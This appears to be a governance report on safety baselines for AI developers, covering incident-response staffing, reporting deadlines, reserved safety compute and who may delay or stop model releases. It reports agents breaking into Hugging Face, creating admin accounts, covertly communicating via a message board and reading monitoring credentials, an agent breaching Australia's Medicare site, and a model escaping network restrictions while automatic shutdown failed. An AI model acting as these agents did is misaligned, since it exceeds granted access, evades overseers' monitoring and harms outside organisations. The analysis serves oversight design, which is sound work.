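| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

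The alert that exposed the break-in came eight days after it began, and OpenAI told the victim about a day later. OpenAI's tools had also raised an alert two weeks before the break-in. In the response to that alert on 27 June, staff investigated it and identified the source, but misjudged how serious it was. That response is therefore not evidence of understaffing.

The response on 5 July had a different weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen some of it in May. More people on the same rota might not have helped. A baseline could have required the responders to include someone who understood how agents behave, and made one role responsible for passing unusual observations between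 research and security. OpenAI has since concluded that recognising such incidents can require expertise from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams.

Shutting the models down required much more than ending one test. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. A baseline therefore needs someone who knows where every copy of a model is running, who may be an infrastructure engineer outside the security team.

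Cleaning up after an attack can also destroy evidence. When responders took the compromised service offline on 5 July, they preserved its storage, but rebuilding the service wiped the live message board. On 20 July, staff examining preserved files from an outside account found Hugging Face credentials in them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, which helped the companies establish that they were probably investigating the same attack. The response team needs someone who can copy evidence and has enough authority to delay repairs until the copies are complete.

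Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that AI agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Security and monitoring staff depend on each other because reviewers can't trust a monitor that an agent may have been able to alter. At least one person should be able to check the monitor against a separate source.

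OpenAI's response drew on teams across the company and outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Few developers could keep that many people on standby. The baseline would instead set a small minimum number of staff to start a response and list the people the developer could call away from other work. It should also show which safety duties would stop while those people were away.

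### What a 30-minute promise costs

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page people at any hour who can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

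The company believes this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is easier to catch an incident after studying it, and the next one may look different. METR has separately tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

A developer can convert a promise like this into a required staffing level. Suppose it keeps one person on call from each of three teams, and nobody is on call for more than a quarter of the weeks they work. With a utilisation factor of 0.8, each person works 41.6 weeks a year and is on call for at most 10.4 of them. Each team therefore needs five qualified people, and the company needs 15. These people can do other work during the day, whereas keeping three seats staffed around the clock by people who are awake would take 16 people with no other duties.

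Keeping staff on call is cheaper than keeping them on shift overnight, but it is slower and easier to get wrong, since someone has to wake up, log in and understand what an unfamiliar agent is doing within half an hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. If it worked reliably, a missed page would interrupt a test instead of leaving an agent uncontrolled, and a developer could justify having fewer people awake at night. The developer would still need competent people to decide when to restart; in July, agents were back on the internet a day after OpenAI resumed its tests.

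### Reporting deadlines

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 limit how long a developer can take to send its first report to the authorities.

| Rule | Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
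| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

New York's RAISE Act will generally allow 72 hours to report an incident. Under the Code, a developer also updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

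The 24-hour deadline includes weekends, so the company needs to be able to reach someone on a Sunday who can judge whether the incident qualifies and send the report. If only one lawyer can do that, the role has no backup. The judgement can be difficult because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. For example, it covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, so an agent that only copied files from a website would probably fall outside that category.

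The Code's reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and California's run from when it discovers the incident. This is reasonable, since a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about, but it means that a developer with poor monitoring can meet every deadline while taking months to notice what its agents have done. A baseline would have to cover detection separately, for example with a required staffing level for searching old logs.

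### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a public website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the Australian government had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

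Documents released by the Australian government make it possible to separate the delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates, in Australian time:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
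| The agency begins to assess the email | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |

The government's handling added to the delay, and the Prime Minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI told Forlini that it had not notified the government sooner because it didn't know about the breach until August. That explains the first delay but not the 29 days that followed. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

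The EU and California deadlines apply to reports to other authorities, so they don't determine whether OpenAI was legally late in telling Australia. Still, 29 days is almost twice the longest deadline for a first report in either set of rules. OpenAI had told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert that led it to investigate. But Hugging Face had already announced that it was under attack, while the Medicare breach was long over and OpenAI had found it in a much larger review.

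The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI had too few people, a slow approval process or some other problem. But OpenAI wrote to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws, which the agency checked daily. A notification officer with an up-to-date list of government contacts could have telephoned a national cybersecurity official the same day. The baseline should therefore require that officer to keep and test such a list, because adding people who don't know whom to call would not make notification faster.

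The first delay shows the value of searching old logs regularly. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. That is far too many for people to read, so software has to search them, while people decide what it should look for and investigate what it finds. If a developer ran such a review every month and spent two weeks investigating the results, it would take at most about six weeks to discover an incident that its live monitors had missed, provided the review recognised it. The staff who do this work could keep office hours. Moving them all to live monitoring would make the rota look stronger but leave older incidents undiscovered.

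## Reserved compute

In August 2026 Anthropic's live monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents. A separate system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read only the 50 or so most urgent, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic had just released. If the software that ranks those flags lost its computing capacity, the company would need about 1,560 people to read all the flagged transcripts, assuming each took half an hour.

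Evaluators depend on compute too. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task on 2% of its attempts. An evaluator with enough compute for 100 attempts has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. With a tenth of the compute, the evaluator can run only ten attempts, and the chance falls to 18%. The company will then probably conclude from the smaller test that the model can't do the task.

In open-ended research, extra staff can partly make up for missing compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. In this model, halving the compute cuts progress by 27%, and a company would need 76% more researchers to make up the loss. The model describes AI research in general, so the exponents for safety research may differ. Extra evaluators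 can't make up for missing compute in a required test, because the test can't run without it.

A safety baseline needs an entry for reserved compute, meaning capacity that the company sets aside for safety work and other teams cannot take. Without a reservation, the chips that run a safety test can be serving paying customers an hour later. Nuclear baselines contain little like this, because a standby cooling pump cannot help a plant sell more electricity. The EU's Code of Practice mentions computational resources but gives no amount.

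### Six terms of a reservation

An auditor can't check a promise of compute without knowing exactly what the company promised. The table lists six terms that would define such a promise and shows how far OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the best-known example, covered each one.

| Term | What it settles | OpenAI's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | How much compute | 20% |
| Denominator | Whether the share is of all compute, research compute, or compute held on a certain date | Compute "secured to date" |
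| Period | When the compute becomes available | Four years, with no schedule |
| Hardware quality | Which chips | Not specified |
| Priority | Who gets the chips when two teams want them | Not specified |
| Qualifying work | What counts as safety | "Superintelligence alignment", by a new team and others |

Safety's share of compute can vary a good deal with the definition of safety and the choice of denominator. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute, and gives a made-up example of such a report. In the example, research that improves the models' capabilities takes 64% of the company's compute, other research takes 4%, and software that checks for misuse takes 4%. If only the other research counts as safety, its share is 4% of all compute or 6% of research compute. If the misuse checks also count,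 the share is 8% of all compute.

Hardware needs its own term because chips differ. Dean and Larsen would convert them to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, to account for differences in speed. But an old cluster might have enough H100-equivalents and still lack the memory to run a large new model well. Old chips can still be useful for some safety work. OpenAI's finance chief writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that the company trains its frontier models on premium hardware and runs high-volume work on cheaper machines. Checking millions of chats for misuse may well suit the cheaper kind.

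### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both resigned the following May, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

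In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" capacity. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

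Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources agreed, and said access had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. Sources also said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. A proper reservation would have made that role unnecessary, because the team would not have had to win the argument again every quarter.

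According to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Longer extracts in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16* attribute the estimate to four people who worked on or closely with the team, and the hardware detail to one researcher, who said that most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better chips for work that made money, which the company disputes. The New Yorker and Fortune may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be fully independent.

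OpenAI describes the pledge differently. In a 2024 letter that Senator Schatz's office published, US senators asked the company what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research if it was not going to dedicate 20%. NDTV reported that OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years. Altman posted that the commitment was to give at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company".

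The original announcement partly supports this account. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was probably never for one team alone. But it also described the new work as an addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer, so counting those efforts towards the 20% would be a very loose reading of the promise. Altman also leaves out "secured to date", which makes the pledge sound like a fifth of all the company's compute. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that most of the compute is yet to come.

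### A fixed amount in a growing fleet

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The method matters if, for example, a company has 100 units of compute when it makes its pledge and triples its fleet every year.

| Year | Fleet | 20 units every year | 20 units spread over four years | A fifth of the current fleet |
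|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 |
| Total | 4,000 | 80 | 20 | 800 |

A company could advertise any of these readings as 20%, but safety work would get 40 times as much compute under the most generous one as under the least generous.

OpenAI's compute did grow at about this rate. Friar puts it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or 6.7% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Spread evenly over four years, it is 0.01 gigawatts a year, or 1.7% of the 2024 figure. If the New Yorker's 1% to 2% refers to OpenAI's compute around the start of 2024, then, roughly speaking, the team received far less than most people would have understood by the pledge, but perhaps not far below 5% a year. OpenAI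 may also have counted chips it had ordered but not yet installed as "secured", in which case it promised more than these figures suggest.

Computing power can grow faster than power capacity, measured in gigawatts, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year. At that rate, a safety team that started with 20% of the company's computing power and kept the same chips would have had 1.25% of the total two years later.

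A company that saves most of its safety compute for the final year also gets less safety from it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. When the extra safety compute is taken from the customers' share, using it early works better under the model's main timing assumptions. In the model, early safety work lowers the chance that full-speed AI development ends in catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so neither number is a forecast. But the argument for using the compute early doesn't depend on these numbers, because safety knowledge can only reduce dangers that arise after somebody has it.

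### What Anthropic has disclosed

No frontier developer appears to have made a comparable pledge in 2025 or 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

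This share measures actual use, and there is no required minimum to compare it with. IT之家 reported Anthropic's warning that the share doesn't directly measure the company's effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A single week is also a small sample, since a big training run could lower the share and a round of testing could raise it. Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work as one possible use of such measurements, which is not a promise of a specific amount.

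Still, the disclosure is more useful than most published safety headcounts because it has a date and a denominator, and outsiders may eventually be able to check it. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data to monitor these figures. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

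### Percentages, tasks and priority

A percentage floor is easy to state and grows with the company, but the percentage is hard to choose. The pseudonymous post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers commit 25% of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on the ECI, a capability index. The figure is the midpoint of an estimate that nuclear plants often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety. Those costs don't show how much compute a developer needs for safety work such as testing models for biological weapons risks.

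A task-based floor is instead the compute a developer needs to run every required evaluation and monitor at full strength, so that staff don't make only ten attempts when a test calls for 100. Take the invented developer that releases six models a year and tests each in four risk domains, and suppose that each domain takes 50,000 chip-hours per release. Its agents use 40 million chip-hours a year, and monitoring them takes 5% as much, or 2 million. A chip that works 90% of the time supplies 7,884 hours a year, so the monitors need 254 chips. Finishing one release's 200,000 chip-hours of testing within four weeks takes another 331. The developer therefore needs 585 chips during testing and 254 the rest of the time. A real developer could take the inputs from its own job records, and should add a margin for tests that have to be repeated.

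If this developer owns 10,000 chips, a 6% floor reserves 600, just enough for the 585 that the listed tasks need during testing. If its agents then do twice as much work, the monitors need 508 chips, the total during testing rises to 839, and the floor is 239 chips short even though the company has kept its promise. If the company instead triples its fleet to serve more customers, with no more releases or agents, the floor rises to 1,800 chips while the listed tasks still need 585. The extra chips could go to alignment research, which a task-based floor mostly leaves out. A task-based floor, like a required headcount, also shrinks if the developer drops tests from its safety framework.

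The company could also give safety jobs priority whenever they need chips. According to Kahn, OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask for extra capacity and usually didn't get it. Priority leaves few chips idle, because other teams can use them until a safety job arrives. But it has to be limited to required work, or a researcher who always wants to run more experiments could stop the company from training anything. Priority is also too slow for live monitoring if a dangerous agent can act before its monitor gets chips. A better rule for monitoring is that no agent may start until the capacity to monitor it is available.

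A baseline could require a developer to reserve chips permanently for monitors, let the staff who run release tests recall chips at short notice, and record a target share of research compute for open-ended alignment work.

### Idle chips, mixed research and relabelling

The most practical objection is that reserved chips would often sit idle. In the example above, 331 chips are busy with release tests for 24 weeks of the year and free for the other 28. Friar reports that OpenAI's revenue closely tracks its compute and had passed $20 billion a year in 2025, so leaving 1% of the fleet idle all year might cost very roughly $200 million in sales. Lending the chips out avoids most of that cost, provided the borrowers run jobs they can interrupt. The developer should practise and time taking the chips back, since borrowed compute is hardest to recover just before a launch.

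Safety and capability research also overlap. The Superalignment team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which could presumably research capabilities too. In Gan's model, committing to a constant share for safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the research also advances capabilities. Dean and Larsen would count any compute that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err towards counting unclear cases as capabilities work, and accept that the boundary can't be drawn exactly.

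Both pairs want to slow AI development by limiting capability research, and a strict rule makes sense for that purpose. If the same rule determined what counts towards a safety floor, it would exclude much useful alignment work. A task-based floor mostly avoids this problem. A required evaluation counts towards it because a safety claim depends on that evaluation, even if the product team also learns from the results.

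A company could relabel other work as safety research to meet a percentage floor for compute as easily as it could for research budgets. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to verify companies' reports on their compute. Dean and Larsen suggest logging the owner, chips, code and data behind each research job, and publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not advance capabilities. They think that, with further checks, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

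That may be accurate enough to enforce a 20% limit on capability research. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that goes to other research in their example, and an auditor could not tell whether a developer had met a safety floor that small or provided none of that compute. A task-based floor is easier to check, because the records of a required test show whether the evaluators made 100 attempts or ten.

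## Decision authority and reporting lines

Suppose an evaluator discovers, two days before a launch, that a quarter of the required biological risk tests are unfinished. The outcome depends on which of four powers the evaluator's role includes.

| Power | What the holder can do | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Give a view that the decision-maker has to hear | An executive reads the evaluator's note and launches on time |
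| To delay | Hold the decision until the company meets a condition or a named executive overrides the hold | The launch waits until the tests finish or the executive orders it in writing |
| To veto | Block the decision unless the board reverses the block | The launch waits until the evaluator agrees |
| To appeal | Take a disagreement past the managers to the board | The board reviews the executive's decision |

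A veto that the chief executive can overrule is only a power to delay. An appeal to the board achieves little if the model is already public when the board meets, so an appeal should automatically hold the launch until the board decides. The board would then need a deadline, perhaps 48 hours, or anyone with a right of appeal could block a launch indefinitely.

A baseline entry such as "the safety team signs off" leaves decision authority and reporting lines unspecified. ONR expects a nuclear operator's description of responsibility and authority to be unambiguous and to leave "no scope for improvisation in normal conditions". It accepts that responders may have to improvise in an accident, but it cites an international standard under which operators specify lines of authority in writing for accidents too.

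### Training, internal use, release and shutdown

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice on severe risks, allows signatories to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. A baseline should cover these three decisions and emergency shutdown, and name in advance who has which power over each.

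Neither the nuclear guidance nor the Code assigns the four powers for individual decisions, so the next table is a proposal. The "risk executive" is a senior manager who does not run research or product development.

| Decision | Consulted | Can delay | Can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Alignment and evaluation leads | Security lead, until the training environment is secure | Risk executive, if the model might cross a dangerous-capability threshold |
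| Using a model internally | Evaluation lead | Monitoring lead, until the monitors cover everything the model will do | Risk executive |
| Releasing a model | Domain specialists | Evaluation lead, until the required tests are complete | Risk executive |
| Emergency shutdown | Nobody beforehand | Nobody; anyone on call can stop the model at once | Nobody, but the risk executive can veto the restart |

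Anyone whose delay the chief executive overrode could appeal to the board.

A company can give many people the power to stop a model because a needless stop does little harm. If ten people can shut down a training run, and each does so needlessly once a year for two hours, the company loses 20 hours, or about 0.2% of the year. But if the same ten people can each veto a release, and each has a 5% chance of doing so wrongly on any given model, the chance of at least one wrongful veto is about 40% per release, assuming they decide independently. Managers would soon look for ways around such a rule. Giving the veto to one executive avoids this problem but leaves the company dependent on one person, so the baseline also needs a deputy with the same powers.

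### How OpenAI stopped its own training

OpenAI documents several uses of stop authority in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reports that immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the account on 18 August. Fortune (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) covered the announcement.

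These stops held up research at OpenAI, which acknowledged that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In its account, OpenAI does not name the person or group that ordered the training pause, or say whether anyone in a safety role could have ordered one against the wishes of research managers. A baseline would have to specify whether a safety role carries that authority.

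The slowdown of Astra, then an upcoming model, had a clearer basis. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For models at the next level down, "High", OpenAI requires safeguards only before release, but at the Critical level it also requires them during development. Under a rule like this, nobody has to make a separate case for stopping once a model has reached the threshold, so whoever decides whether it has reached the threshold has much of the power.

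OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts also makes stopping the default. If the responding teams disagree about whether an alert is false, they have presumably not shown that it is, so OpenAI would expect them to pause the activity.

An incident on 20 September exposed a weakness that no allocation of authority would have fixed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), citing OpenAI's incident report, describes a research model that found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If this was a highest-priority alert, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours earlier.

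A baseline should record each on-call person's authority to stop a model and how they would do it, and the company should time them doing it in drills. Whoever acknowledges an alert should also be responsible for confirming that the model has stopped.

Restarting work calls for more caution than stopping it. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet again a day after its cybersecurity tests resumed. After the September incident, OpenAI required itself to validate its fixes and complete more adversarial testing before restarting, and decided not to resume training the model involved. The baseline should name the person who judges whether the company has met such conditions, and that person should not be the manager whose project is waiting to restart.

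Competition limits what any of these powers can achieve. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. The article cautioned that there was no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would do so. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. A risk executive can veto only their own company's model, and colleagues will ask what the delay achieved if a rival releases a similar model the following week.

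### Pay, budget and dismissal

Decision authority is what a person may decide. The reporting line determines who sets that person's pay and budget, and who can dismiss them. Two evaluation leads could have the same power to delay a release, but one reports to the risk executive and the other to the head of product, whose bonus depends on the launch date. The second lead may expect to be penalized for a delay at the next pay review, even if nobody has made a threat.

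Control of the budget can matter as much: OpenAI's Superalignment team had a mandate but no control over the computing power it needed.

For each role with the power to delay or veto, the baseline should state who sets the holder's pay, who sets the budget and who must consent to a dismissal. For the risk executive, all three should involve a board committee. Otherwise, a chief executive could end a veto by replacing the person who used it. This arrangement would give less protection if the board rarely disagrees with the chief executive.

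It also would not stop people from leaving. Axios reported that, by mid-August, OpenAI had recently lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; and two others who had led safety or alignment teams. A successor inherits the powers the company gave the role, but not the predecessor's personal influence. An interim head should have the same written powers from the first day.

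The Code covers these matters only briefly. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include giving risk staff enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking, and not dismissing or demoting people who report severe risks to the authorities. An evaluator who delays a launch without contacting any authority would have to rely on the more general language about independence.

### Five levels in the EU Code

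The Code divides responsibility for severe risks among five levels of an organisation. A signatory that adopts the arrangement in the table is presumed to have met this part of the Code.

| Level | Responsibility | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Board, or another independent supervisory body | Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A risk or audit committee |
| Executives | Owning the risks, including the response to serious incidents | Head of research or head of product |
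| | Supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and conducting risk assessments | Chief risk officer |
| Operational teams | Managing the risks in their own area | Managers of a research field or product |
| Internal assurance | Advising the board on whether the risk management is adequate | Head of internal audit |
| External assurance | Adding an outside check where appropriate | An independent auditor |

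The two assurance levels apply only "if available", and smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to a single board member. A signatory can also meet the requirement in some other way.

A practical advantage of making the head of research own the risks is that the person whose work creates a danger has to manage it and can't treat safety as another department's problem. The Code pairs this with a second executive, who monitors the first and must not also be responsible for research or product development.

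That second executive resembles the risk executive proposed above, but the Code's list of responsibilities does not include a veto. A chief risk officer could assess a model, object to its release and be overruled, and the company would still have followed the recommended structure. The European Commission requires signatories to describe, in the report they submit on each model, how they decided to proceed, but officials would usually learn this only around the time of release. A baseline would let them see beforehand who had the power to stop a release.

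### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for the Code and California's law and confirmed that its *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company reviews the evidence and can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and sets the resources. A board committee oversees major releases, according to OpenAI (2025).

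In the terms used here, the advisory group mainly has a right to be consulted, though it has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI also expects the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. That guidance is reasonable for an adviser but would be odd for someone whose job is to stop an unsafe launch.

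The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the other release and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. A baseline should record who can approve such a change, because that person could alter the result of an evaluation by lowering the standard, without overruling the evaluator.

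OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, groups several decisions together. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may approve a model for continued development and internal use, and may release it. A baseline needs a separate entry for each decision because the risks can differ. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test with reduced safeguards, so evidence about a fully protected public version would have been of little use in assessing them.

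Anthropic gives one safety role a more definite part in the decision. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer both approve each risk report, and the officer also oversees the allocation of resources. If either can refuse approval, the officer has something close to a veto over the report. A baseline would have to specify whether a refusal also holds back the model, and who could dismiss the officer for refusing.

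The ratings that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 also show the difference between the companies. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The frameworks of the other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, apparently described no such role, and the median score was 0%. Google DeepMind may assign the same duties to a committee, but a committee is harder to hold responsible for a particular decision unless its rules state who can block a release and what happens when members disagree.

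### How the frameworks scored on governance

Stelling and colleagues produced the ratings at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. They adapted their 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored 12 companies on every criterion and supported each score with an explanation and quotations from the framework.

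Risk governance, one of the four groups of criteria, covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median governance score was 20%. The "peer ceiling", which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, was 75%.

The ceiling takes the highest score on each criterion, so it can reach 75% even if no company scores that overall. For example, if there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 75% for its risk officer and nothing for internal audit while another did the reverse, each would average 37.5%, but the ceiling would be 75%. The real figure therefore shows that companies have already written down most of the practices between them, though not all at the same company.

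Governance had the largest gap of the four groups, at 55 percentage points. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17% and the ceiling only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, a missing line of authority is one of the easier defects to fix, since a company can decide who may delay a release without waiting for those methods.

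The scores measure published commitments, which may differ from what a company does. A developer would score well with an impressive policy that its managers ignored, and badly if its safety chief had power that wasn't documented. The method also records whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and some of the scoring is subjective. The frameworks often leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. This is the finding most relevant to a baseline, and it doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

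### Independence and integration

ONR's guidance is that one person should not both run an activity and oversee it, though this is an expectation rather than a legal ban. At an AI developer, for example, a research director who wants to finish a training run has a motive to read an ambiguous test result generously, and may sincerely believe that reading.

The case for integrating safety staff into research teams is that a separate safety team can lose information and influence. Before the Hugging Face attack, one OpenAI team had seen agents using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a later alert didn't know about it. The Superalignment team relied on Ilya Sutskever's influence to get computing power. Safety staff who work alongside researchers might hear about strange behaviour sooner and be able to change a training run before it starts.

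Nuclear practice allows some safety work to sit within the operating organisation but requires oversight to be separate. Maintainers and control room staff do safety work every day, and ONR wants them in the baseline. It also cites a European standard under which operators consider safety together with their other demands. Under the same arrangement, an AI developer could have alignment staff work within research, but the people who judge whether the result is safe enough would report elsewhere.

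OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 put safety and research work under one executive. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese took the new position of Vice President of Research and Safety. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent successor to Heidecke, the departing head.

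Heidecke's work had included model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. The alignment and reward work helps build the model, so there is a good case for moving it closer to research. In August, in an explanation of its safeguards rather than the merger, OpenAI reported that it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. A team outside research would find that difficult. But the evaluations check what the researchers have built, and moving them under the same executive weakens the separation that ONR looks for.

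OpenAI has signed the Code, and under the Code's recommended structure Glaese could own the risks but could not be the executive who monitors them. Another executive could monitor them, so the merger alone would not conflict with that structure. The merger also affects the 30-minute rule, because safety and research, two of the three teams that respond to the most serious alerts, now have the same leader.

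The new structure did not prevent a costly training pause within weeks of the merger, which is some evidence in its favour. But the pause followed a public attack on another company, when stopping was relatively easy to justify. A harder test would be an ambiguous result that worried only the evaluators just before a profitable launch. The alerts that OpenAI misjudged in June and early July came before the merger was reported, so they don't show that the previous structure worked better.

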